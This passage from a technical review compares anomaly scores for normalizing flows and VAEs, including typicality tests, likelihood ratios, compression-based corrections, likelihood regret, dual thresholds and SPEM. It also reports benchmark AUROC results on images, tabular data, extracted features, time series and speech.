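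| Trained on | Test images | All levels from the encoder | Lowest level predicted (k = 1) | Two lowest predicted (k = 2) | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 8.74 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.35 | 6.62 | 25.1 | 4.3 | 22.8 |

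When all levels come from the encoder, both models assign higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. Predicting the lowest level instead reverses this for the digits. For the house numbers, the model has to predict two levels, and at k = 1 they still score as more familiar than the photographs.

The AUROC for MNIST rose from 0.268 with the ordinary ELBO to 0.964 with the score at k = 1, and to 0.984 when Havtorn and colleagues tightened the ordinary bound with 250 importance samples. The second bound alone reached only 0.593 at k = 1, so most of the improvement comes from the subtraction. On SVHN, the score at k = 2 reached 0.811 with a four-level model and 0.891 with BIVA.

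These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues chose the k with the highest AUROC for each test dataset, which requires examples of the anomalies. For practical use, they suggest computing the score at every k and flagging an input if any score differs clearly from those of familiar images. The AUROC figures do not measure how well that rule would work or how many false alarms it would cause.

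The score also relies on anomalies differing from normal inputs in high-level content. Havtorn and colleagues expect it to fail when the difference is in fine detail, as with sensor noise or a faint scratch. They sketch a complementary bound for such cases but leave testing it to later work.

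## Anomaly scores built to correct the likelihood, tested on both models

Training a model to rank unfamiliar images correctly usually takes examples of those images. Many researchers have instead kept the trained model and changed the score. Their corrections need something beyond the model, such as reference images, a second model, a compressor or features from another network. Researchers developed most of these corrections on flows or PixelCNN++, and a correction that works on those models may not work on a VAE. For every score below, a higher value means a more suspicious input.

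### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the typical-set condition, under which unusually high likelihoods are as suspicious as low ones, into a test for a batch of M inputs:

ε = | −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H |,

where the sum runs over the batch and H is the model's entropy. They estimated H by averaging −log p over the training images, which worked markedly better than averaging over the model's own samples. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of M images from held-out normal data and took the value of ε that 99% of these batches stayed below. The test needs normal reference images but no anomalies, and it applies to any model whose likelihood one can compute or approximate.

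The batch size matters because averaging M scores divides their standard deviation by √M. If the scores of normal images have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension and those of unfamiliar images are shifted by 0.5, the shift is one standard deviation for a single image but more than three for the average of ten. The table shows the share of batches that the test flagged for three models trained on Fashion-MNIST. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

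| Model | MNIST, batches of 2 | MNIST, batches of 10 | NotMNIST, batches of 2 | NotMNIST, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 14% | 100% | 8% | 69% |
| PixelCNN | 56% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | 37% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

The test flagged 2% to 4% of the batches of new clothing images. It works on the VAE unchanged, and the VAE does best of the three models on letters. PixelCNN gives letters and clothes almost the same range of likelihoods, so no test based on its likelihood can separate them. The likelihoods also overlapped for a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, and even batches of 200 images did not help. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten.

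A batch test is useful only if all the images in a batch come from one source, and results with single images are more modest. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored each image by the distance of its log-likelihood from the average. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.845 on SVHN and 0.458 on CelebA. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 on SVHN, so reversing it would have given 0.917. The distance score does worse than that because it doesn't assume in advance which side of the average the anomalies will fall on. Kim and Yoon repeated the single-image test in 2026 and got 0.887 on SVHN with a Residual Flow but only 0.493 with a Glow.

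Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that typicality and competing scores reduce a model to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Their alternative also compares the densities of parts of an input, but it requires a special type of model that can compute those densities.

### Subtracting the likelihood of a second model

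A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, which makes it an attractive score. Let p be the trained model and p₀ a reference model of inputs in general. The score is

log p₀(x) − log p(x),

which is high when the reference model finds the input more likely than the trained model does. The methods differ in where p₀ comes from.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained p₀ themselves. They assume that an input consists of a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S that are independent, so p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). In Fashion-MNIST, the background is the black area around the garment, and the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. Their background model p₀ has the same design as p, but they trained it on images in which they had replaced a random share μ of the values with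 other random values. This destroys shapes but should preserve general statistics. If both models assign the background the same likelihood, the background terms cancel, leaving log p₀(x_S) − log p(x_S).

The correction raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++ models from 0.089 to 0.994 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A later replication, *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022), reports slightly lower figures and suggests that its simpler PixelCNN++ may be the reason. On bacterial DNA, where the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, the correction raised the AUROC for sequences from newly discovered bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755.

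The method needs a second training run and a value for μ. Ren and colleagues chose μ using other unfamiliar images, NotMNIST for the clothing model and greyscale CIFAR-10 for the colour model. They report that simulated anomalies can be used instead. They did not test the method on a flow or a VAE.

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as p₀. A lossless code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the ratio becomes

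S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed length in bits per input value. Suppose a flow needs 3.5 bits per value for a photograph that the compressor stores in 5.5, and 2.4 bits for a house number that the compressor stores in 3.6. The scores are −2.0 and −1.2, so the house number is now the more suspicious image, although its likelihood is higher.

This correction makes sense because a flow's likelihood varies with how well an image compresses. Across a dozen datasets, the log-likelihood from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 correlated at −0.94 with PNG file length. Compressed length alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood. With the subtraction, Glow's AUROC was 0.950 on SVHN and 0.863 on CelebA.

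Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free, but the user has to choose a compressor, and the choice matters:

| Glow trained on | Tested against | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |

FLIF, the most modern of the three compressors, is a reasonable default. JPEG2000 does better than FLIF on SVHN but no better than guessing on MNIST. The results also depend on the size of the flow. When Serrà and colleagues increased the number of layers from 32 to 96, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.765 to 0.950.

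Some of the smaller gains are also less than they seem. Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the training images, which a model fits slightly too well, so even new CIFAR-10 photographs got an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5. Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 is a small improvement over that baseline.

### The same corrections on a VAE

In 2020 Xiao and colleagues applied both corrections to a VAE with 100 latent variables. For the likelihood ratio, they trained a second VAE on damaged images and chose the best of three values of μ. The table gives AUROCs for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, including those for their own score, likelihood regret.

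| Test images | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| Constant colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.974 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The complexity correction succeeds on SVHN and fails on noise for the same reason. The VAE's bits per dimension span a narrow range, so differences in compressed length dominate the corrected score. A small correction is enough to cancel the higher likelihood the VAE assigns to house numbers than to photographs.

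The correction makes noise harder to detect. Noise hardly compresses, so L is about 8 bits. The VAE gives noise 5.98 bits per dimension, for a score of about −2.0. It gives a photograph 4.12 bits, for a score of 4.12 − L, so the photograph looks more anomalous than the noise whenever PNG stores the photograph in fewer than about 6.1 bits per value. Glow gives noise 9.38 bits, so a photograph would have to compress to under 2.7 bits per value to look more anomalous than noise.

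On this VAE, the corrected score is close to a rule that flags whatever compresses well, without using the model. In the tests by Serrà and colleagues, that rule would have scored 0.923 on SVHN and 0.000 on noise, compared with 0.912 and 0.032 for the VAE's corrected score.

But the noise result depends on the doubtful figure of 5.98 bits, which is below the 8-bit minimum for fully random noise. If the VAE had needed at least 8 bits, the correction would have worked, because the noise would have scored about 0 or more, and a photograph could match that only if PNG compressed it better than a VAE trained on such photographs. The failure may therefore be an artefact, though it still shows how little margin the VAE's likelihood leaves.

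The likelihood ratio's 0.265 on SVHN needs a different explanation. Xiao and colleagues point out that the score relies on the difference in how well two models predict individual pixels, and argue that a VAE's bottleneck smooths this difference away. But the bottleneck cannot be the whole cause, because the likelihood ratio reached only 0.299 on the same pair when Kamkari and colleagues applied it to a flow in 2024. Kim and Yoon got about 0.85 with two other flows. How well the background model cancels the background seems to vary greatly between implementations.

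### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed their score around the part that a flow does not have, the encoder. To score an image x, they proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of x with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Hold the decoder fixed and run 100 optimization steps on the encoder's weights to raise the ELBO of x alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
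4. Subtract the first estimate from the second. The difference is the likelihood regret.

A version that needs less computation adjusts only the mean and variance of the latent distribution for x. The method needs no extra data or second model, but the optimization takes up to 0.3 seconds per image.

The gap formula for the ELBO shows what the score measures. Adjusting the encoder changes its KL divergence to the true posterior but not log p(x), which cancels:

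regret(x) = KL(trained encoder ‖ posterior) − KL(best encoder ‖ posterior).

The score therefore ignores the density that ranks simple images too high. Havtorn and colleagues' score for hierarchical VAEs ignores it too. The score measures how much worse the encoder handles an input than it could. In the earlier one-variable example, the regret is 1.00 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2, although x = 2 has the lower density.

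Xiao and colleagues estimate the log-likelihoods in steps 1 and 3 with an importance-weighted bound. With enough samples, both bounds would converge to the same log p(x) and the regret would vanish, so a better estimate of the likelihood would eventually make the detector worse. A flow computes log p(x) exactly, so its regret would always be zero.

Re-optimizing the decoder changes log p(x) itself. A decoder with millions of weights can learn to reproduce any single image, familiar or not. If it did so perfectly, the second estimate would approach log 1 = 0 and the regret would equal the original negative log-likelihood. When Xiao and colleagues re-optimized the encoder and decoder together on the CIFAR-10 model, the results on SVHN house numbers and CelebA photographs were close to this prediction, with AUROCs of 0.195 and 0.488 against 0.193 and 0.465 for the plain likelihood. On noise,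 the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.002, probably because a decoder cannot memorize noise in a limited number of steps, so its likelihood improves little. Adjusting only the encoder avoids both problems because every reconstruction still passes through the latent variables and the unchanged decoder.

The encoder version of the regret reached 0.988 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and stayed between 0.835 and 0.873 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN as β ranged from 0.1 to 10. It did worse on larger networks, falling to 0.790 on SVHN when the VAE was four times as wide. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which raises the regret of new images from the training distribution. LSUN and CelebA, whose textures resemble CIFAR-10's, remained difficult for every score in the table.

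Another score adds a code's distance from the average training code to the reconstruction error. It reached 0.877 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST but only 0.279 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so combining the two partial scores of a bottleneck does not by itself fix the ranking.

### Two thresholds on a flow

Kamkari and colleagues reason that an image with a high density but a low intrinsic dimension lies in a region that holds almost no probability. Their detector accepts an input only if it passes both tests:

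log p(x) ≥ t₁ and dim(x) ≥ t₂.

They estimate dim(x), the local intrinsic dimension, from the flow itself by counting the singular values above a cutoff τ in the Jacobian of the map from latent space to data. Each singular value is the factor by which the map stretches one independent direction. In the earlier linear example, the singular values are 3.04 and 0.5, so a cutoff of 1 gives a dimension of one and a cutoff of 0.1 gives two.

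No single cutoff τ worked on all datasets, so τ was set to make the estimates on training images match those from a standard method that examines each image's nearest neighbours. This requires the training images but no anomalies. It also requires the whole Jacobian, which has 3,072 × 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 photograph and which flows are designed to avoid computing.

The table compares four scores on the same trained flows.

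| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.864 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
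| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The dual threshold performs best or ties for best on every pair except Fashion-MNIST against Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), and it is the only correction that never does worse than the plain likelihood.

Part of this advantage comes from how Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC. With two thresholds, many pairs (t₁, t₂) give the same false alarm rate but different detection rates. They plot the best detection rate at each false alarm rate and take the area under that boundary. Setting t₂ to zero recovers the plain likelihood detector, so the boundary can never lie below the plain ROC curve. The exact ties in the last three rows are therefore expected when the dimension adds nothing. A user has to fix both thresholds without seeing the anomalies, and a poor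 t₂ could reduce accuracy on SVHN-trained models too. Choosing the best pairs can't by itself explain the rise from 0.063 to 0.936, since no choice of t₁ alone comes close. Still, 0.936 is an upper limit on what a user could achieve with this flow.

### Losses where the likelihood already worked

The bottom rows of the table also show that a correction can spoil a good detector. Most papers that propose a correction train on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST and test on simpler images. Kamkari and colleagues think that the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio are in effect overfitted to these known failures. Others have also found that corrections can make good detectors worse. The next table gives the AUROC for models trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, a pair on which the plain likelihood works well.

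| Model | Tested by | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 |
| Residual Flow | Kim and Yoon | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| Glow | Kim and Yoon | 0.992 | 0.527 | 0.108 |
| VAE | Xiao and colleagues | 0.982 | 0.524 | 0.936 |

Xiao and colleagues also applied the complexity correction to a Glow model and got 0.518 on this pair. This is likely because flows and compressors both predict pixels from their neighbours. Both need many bits to encode a busy photograph, so the subtraction removes the difference that had identified the photograph as unfamiliar.

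Residual Flow loses almost nothing on this pair, but when it is trained on MNIST and tested against Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC falls from 0.979 with the plain likelihood to 0.341 with the complexity correction and 0.087 with the likelihood ratio. Such losses occur in every model tested, with no split between models with and without a bottleneck. Likelihood regret lowers the SVHN-trained VAE's AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.982 to 0.924, but raises it on constant images from 0.213 to 1.000.

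A user could correct the likelihood if they knew that the anomalies would be plainer than the normal inputs, or leave it alone if they knew the opposite. Without that knowledge, a correction such as the likelihood ratio catches some anomalies that the likelihood misses, but misses others that the likelihood catches.

### Noise scaled by similarity

Kim and Yoon tried to handle both cases with semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM). They had found that adding noise to house numbers alone restores the ranking, but a detector cannot know which inputs are unfamiliar. SPEM estimates this with ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It stores the classifier's features for every training image and computes λ, the highest cosine similarity between the features of the test image and any stored ones. It then adds normal noise whose strength depends on λ,

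x′ = x + noise, with standard deviation (1 − λ)α,

and uses −log p(x′) as the score. The constant α is 0.4 for their Residual Flow. An image with λ = 0.9 gets noise of standard deviation 0.04, and one with λ = 0.6 gets 0.16, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Noisier images have lower densities, so the dissimilar image becomes more suspicious.

SPEM needs no further training, but it relies on the classifier, which was trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Kim and Yoon therefore also tested the similarity λ without a flow, and a variant in which the flow receives only the noise, not the image.

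| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | SPEM | SPEM, noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Similarity alone matches or beats SPEM on nine of Kim and Yoon's ten pairs, and SPEM is ahead by 0.0003 on the tenth. They do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone.

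The noise-only variant shows why. Its score depends on the image only through λ, which sets the strength of the noise. The flow converts that strength into a density, and the randomness of the noise can only add error. So this variant cannot beat the best possible use of λ, and in the experiments it never beats λ itself. Its success comes from ResNet-152's features. Kim and Yoon instead conclude that entropy, not content, governs a flow's likelihood. The experiment supports that claim, but it also means that the density contributes almost nothing to the detection.

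They did look for cases where the flow adds information. In one test, using a Residual Flow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separate the two datasets only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.76. SPEM raised this to 0.816, so the flow contributed information. But the plain likelihood of that flow reaches 0.997 on the same pair, so adding the noise lost most of the flow's ability to separate the datasets.

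In another test, they trained on MNIST and used digits with 15 kinds of corruption as the unfamiliar images. SPEM's largest lead over similarity alone was about 0.01, on brightened digits (0.992 against 0.983). Both did poorly on rotated digits (0.618 for SPEM, 0.620 for similarity alone). Rotation hardly changes a digit's complexity or the classifier's features.

### Requirements and range of results

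The table gives the best and worst results for each score on each family of models, from the experiments described above and others in the same papers. All figures are AUROC values except those marked as batch tests. The training images come first in each pair.

| Score | Model | Needed beyond the trained model | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality, single images | Flow | Normal reference images | 1.000 (CIFAR-10, noise) | 0.363 (CIFAR-10, CelebA) |
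| Typicality, batches | VAE | Normal reference images; batches from a single source | 100% of batches of 10 flagged (Fashion-MNIST, NotMNIST) | 37% of pairs flagged (Fashion-MNIST, MNIST) |
| Likelihood ratio | Flow | Second model trained on damaged images | 0.996 (SVHN, CelebA) | 0.087 (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST) |
| Likelihood ratio | VAE | Second model trained on damaged images | 1.000 (CIFAR-10, noise) | 0.136 (SVHN, constant colour) |
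| Complexity correction | Flow | Lossless compressor | 1.000 (CIFAR-10, MNIST) | 0.341 (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST) |
| Complexity correction | VAE | Lossless compressor | 1.000 (CIFAR-10, constant colour) | 0.032 (CIFAR-10, noise) |
| Likelihood regret | VAE | Optimization of the encoder for each image | 1.000 (SVHN, MNIST) | 0.611 (CIFAR-10, LSUN) |
| Dual threshold | Flow | Training images to calibrate the dimension; a second threshold | 1.000 (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST) | 0.655 (CIFAR-10, CelebA) |
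| SPEM | Flow | Pretrained classifier; stored features of the training images | 1.000 (CelebA, SVHN) | 0.618 (MNIST, rotated MNIST) |

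## Results on tables, extracted features, time series and particle collisions

Almost every reversed ranking described so far came from images. A row in a table of payments or blood tests typically has tens of columns instead of thousands of pixels, and neighbouring columns need not resemble each other. A flow therefore gains less likelihood by predicting a value from its neighbours, and plain likelihood works much better as an anomaly score.

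### Plain likelihood on 47 tables

*Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tests a flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detectors. Kim, Phee and Yoon trained on half of each dataset's normal rows, tested on the other half plus the anomalies, and compared the flow with 13 other detectors. The table shows results for the flow and five of the others.

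| Detector | Basis of the score | Mean AUROC | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Negative log-likelihood | 0.858 | 3.7 |
| DRL | Learned representation of normal rows | 0.836 | 5.0 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around a row compared with that around its neighbours | 0.817 | 6.1 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a row | 0.801 | 6.2 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal rows | 0.656 | 10.3 |
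| DAGMM | Density of a compressed code and its reconstruction error | 0.647 | 11.5 |

The flow came first or second on 40% of the tables and ninth or lower on only 6%. It also beat the typicality test on every aggregate measure. This fits the earlier results on images, where corrections often made detection worse if the likelihood already ranked inputs correctly.

The main comparison uses NICE, an early flow that, like the constant-volume Glow, never rescales its inputs. The benchmark's main result therefore does not test the volume term, which favoured house numbers in Glow. RealNVP, which does rescale values, scored lower than NICE on every aggregate measure. MAF, a more flexible autoregressive flow, trained stably on only seven of the tables in that test and scored lower than NICE on five of them.

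The comparison includes no VAE. The closest method is DAGMM, which compresses each row with an autoencoder and fits a Gaussian mixture to the code and the reconstruction error. Its low score is weak evidence against bottlenecks in general, since DAGMM also ranked near the bottom of an older comparison in which VAEs did well.

The tuning was also generous because it used labelled anomalies. For each method, Kim and colleagues chose the single configuration with the highest mean AUROC over all 47 tables. This treated every method equally and avoided tuning to each table, but a bank with no examples of fraud could not choose its settings this way.

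### Counting counterintuitive results

A low AUROC can mean that a flow ranks inputs in the wrong order or that the anomalies are simply hard to find. Kim and colleagues separate the two by comparing the flow with its competitors. They call a result counterintuitive if

- the share of competitors with a higher AUROC than the flow exceeds a limit β, and
- the smallest lead among those competitors exceeds a limit γ.

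CIFAR-10 against SVHN easily meets both conditions, because Glow has an AUROC of 0.064 while other detectors exceed 0.9. None of the 47 tables met both conditions with β between 8/13 and 12/13 and γ between 0.3 and 0.6.

The second condition is very strict. If twelve competitors scored 0.95 and the thirteenth scored 0.07, a flow that scored 0.06 would not receive the label, because the smallest lead over it is only 0.01. Using the largest lead instead of the smallest would not change the finding at these values of γ, because the largest lead that any competitor had over the flow on any table was 0.166.

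The flow's ranking was reversed (AUROC below 0.5) on only one table, yeast, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the 13 competitors also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the best reached only 0.632. The flow scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on four other tables.

### Low dimension and weak correlation

Kim and colleagues offer two reasons why tables are easier. The first extends Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy argument. If the columns are independent and the entropy difference outweighs the KL divergence in each of them, the anomalies' average advantage in log-density grows in proportion to the number of columns, while the random scatter of the log-densities grows more slowly. A reversal should therefore get worse as the number of columns rises.

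In the earlier example, where the source is standard normal and the anomalies have half its standard deviation, the AUROC of a perfect density falls from 0.30 with one column to 0.20 with two and 0.02 with ten. Many tables in ADBench have ten columns or more, so low dimension alone cannot prevent this drop. The anomalies in these tables must also seldom be more tightly clustered than the normal rows.

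Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by converting images into nearly independent components and training a RealNVP on only some of those components. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood.

| Trained on | Tested against | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
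| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Reducing the dimension moves every result towards 0.5, whether it started above or below. The three reversed rankings become weaker but remain reversed even with 30 components, which is fewer than the number of columns in many tables.

The second reason is that columns in a table depend on one another less than pixels do. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of input values. The ratio is at most 2% for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but between 39% and 81% for four example tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% have a ratio below 50%. That share is hard to interpret without the corresponding one for the 19 tables on which the flow ranked first or second.

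### Flows and VAEs on the same tables

Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, ran both families on the same 40 tables. They tried 100 random configurations of each model and selected the best in two ways. The first used half of the available anomalies to find the configuration with the highest AUROC. The second used only normal data, taking the configuration with the lowest average anomaly score on held-out normal rows for neural networks and recommended default settings for classical methods. The table shows how some of the 24 methods ranked under each rule.

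| Method | Place when tuned with known anomalies | Place when tuned on normal data only |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 1 | 2 |
| VAE | 2 | 10 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | 5 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6 | 1 |
| MAF (flow) | 7 | 4 |
| RealNVP (flow) | 8 | 3 |
| SPTN (flow) | 10 | 5 |
| DAGMM | 23 | 23 |

The VAE outperforms all three flows when tuned with known anomalies and does worse than all three when tuned without them. This is probably because a flow's score is its training objective, so the configuration with the lowest score on normal rows is also the best density model. A VAE's usual score is its reconstruction error, and choosing the lowest error favours a bottleneck loose enough to reconstruct anomalies too. The same problem occurred in the brain-scan experiments.

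Škvára and colleagues found that many methods did worse when tuned on a very small number of anomalies than when tuned on normal data alone. The effect was clearest for the one-class SVM and also appeared to some extent for the VAE. RealNVP, the Wasserstein autoencoder and nearest neighbours lost accuracy more slowly.

The VAE also has more settings to tune, including the choice of anomaly score. On these tables the full ELBO did poorly. The best score was the reconstruction term alone, averaged over 100 latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution. Computing it took 12 to 19 seconds per table on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a single reconstruction from the latent mean. Decoders that learned a separate noise level for each column did better than decoders with one noise level.

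Most neighbouring methods in the ranking do not differ significantly. Škvára and colleagues estimate that they would need another 51 tabular datasets to find a significant difference between the one-class SVM and the VAE, even if the ranks stayed the same. The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. Restricting the one-class SVM to a common default worsened its average rank from 2.9 to 8.1, and it finished near the bottom in Kim and colleagues' benchmark.

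### Flows on features from a pretrained network

A pretrained network can also convert an image into a list of features, much like a table row, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with EfficientNet. The compression then comes before the density estimate, as in the two-step models, but the compressing network need not have been trained on the normal images.

ADBench includes ten datasets of such features, five from images and five from text. One comes from MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Kim and colleagues compared the NICE flow with six other neural detectors on the features.

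| Source of the features | Flow (AUROC) | Best other neural detector (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| MVTec AD | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| MNIST-C (corrupted digits) | 0.895 | 0.884 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.501 | 0.540 |

The flow leads on nine of the ten datasets, usually by a small margin. On SVHN and IMDb every detector is close to guessing, which suggests that the features lack the information that the task needs. (In ADBench, the SVHN task is to tell one digit from the others, so 0.584 is not comparable with the earlier results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.)

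The MVTec AD figure understates what flows can do in factory inspection because it is based on a single list of features for each photograph, and a small scratch has little effect on that list. Systems built for inspection usually fit the flow to features at each position in the image, which lets them locate the defect and generally gives higher detection scores.

Kim and colleagues attribute the success on features to their higher intrinsic dimension, which they estimate at 23 for CIFAR-10's features and 11 for its pixels. But with 512 features, the ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of features is only about 4.5%, much closer to the images' 2% than to the tables' 39% or more. A simpler explanation, which Kirichenko and colleagues gave for their own flow on image features, is that the pretrained network had already learned which differences matter.

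### Time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart recording or a server's load. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, used a conditional flow, which receives the recent past as an extra input and gives the density of the next measurement. They also required the latent variables to follow a simple rule over time. Their average at time t is

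μ_t = A μ_{t−1} + b,

where training sets A and b. If the model fits, subtracting μ_t from the latent vectors of a normal series leaves independent standard normal values.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a second score besides the likelihood. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the latent values in a window of consecutive time steps and that of a standard normal. The threshold comes from statistical theory, so setting it requires no examples of anomalies. Like the typicality test, this score applies to a group of inputs from one source, which a time series naturally provides.

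Baumgartner and colleagues altered the frequency in some stretches of an artificial series and the amplitude in others. The likelihood revealed the frequency changes but not the amplitude changes, because the flow mapped the altered values to regions of high density. The latent test detected both. Its average precision was 0.82 with a window of 64 steps, compared with 0.79 for the likelihood, but it fell to 0.58 with a window of 200, which blurs short anomalies.

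The order changed on real data from TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,080 series whose main measure resembles average precision but tolerates small errors in timing. The likelihood scored 0.41 and the latent test 0.34 on single-variable series, and they scored 0.35 and 0.29 on series with several variables. Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that the real anomalies are often isolated spikes, which the likelihood detects immediately but which are hidden by averaging over a window. The latent rule also failed to fit some of the data, and none of the single-variable heart recordings passed the model's check on its training series.

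Baumgartner and colleagues list results for both the flow's likelihood and an ordinary autoencoder on five groups of single-variable series. The likelihood did better on four of them, though the scores vary widely within each group. Neither of the flow's scores led the benchmark. The likelihood came seventh with 0.42, just behind principal component analysis, a much older linear method. The leader, a pretrained model adjusted to the benchmark, reached 0.55.

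### Speech and spectra

Speech brings back the weakness seen on images. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used F5-TTS, a speech synthesizer trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings, to find mispronounced sounds. F5-TTS is a continuous flow. Instead of a stack of layers, it has one network that gives a velocity v at every point and time, and a noise sample follows these velocities from time 0 to time 1 to become speech. To score a recording x, the model runs backwards to the noise point x₀ and computes

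log p(x) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫ Tr J(t) dt,

where J is the table of derivatives of v along the path and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The integral replaces the volume term. In practice a computer approximates both the path and the trace, so the density is no longer exact.

Cao and colleagues scored each speech sound separately and treated the rest of the recording as context. They tested on 5,180 recordings of 78 children aged 6 to 11, in which experts had marked the errors. They also tried scores based on the shape of the path, since training encourages straight paths for familiar data. The relative version of each score compares its value under two conditions, much like a likelihood ratio.

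| Score | AUROC, absolute | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Base density of the noise point alone | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Distance from the typical radius | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Alignment with a straight path | 0.516 | 0.738 |

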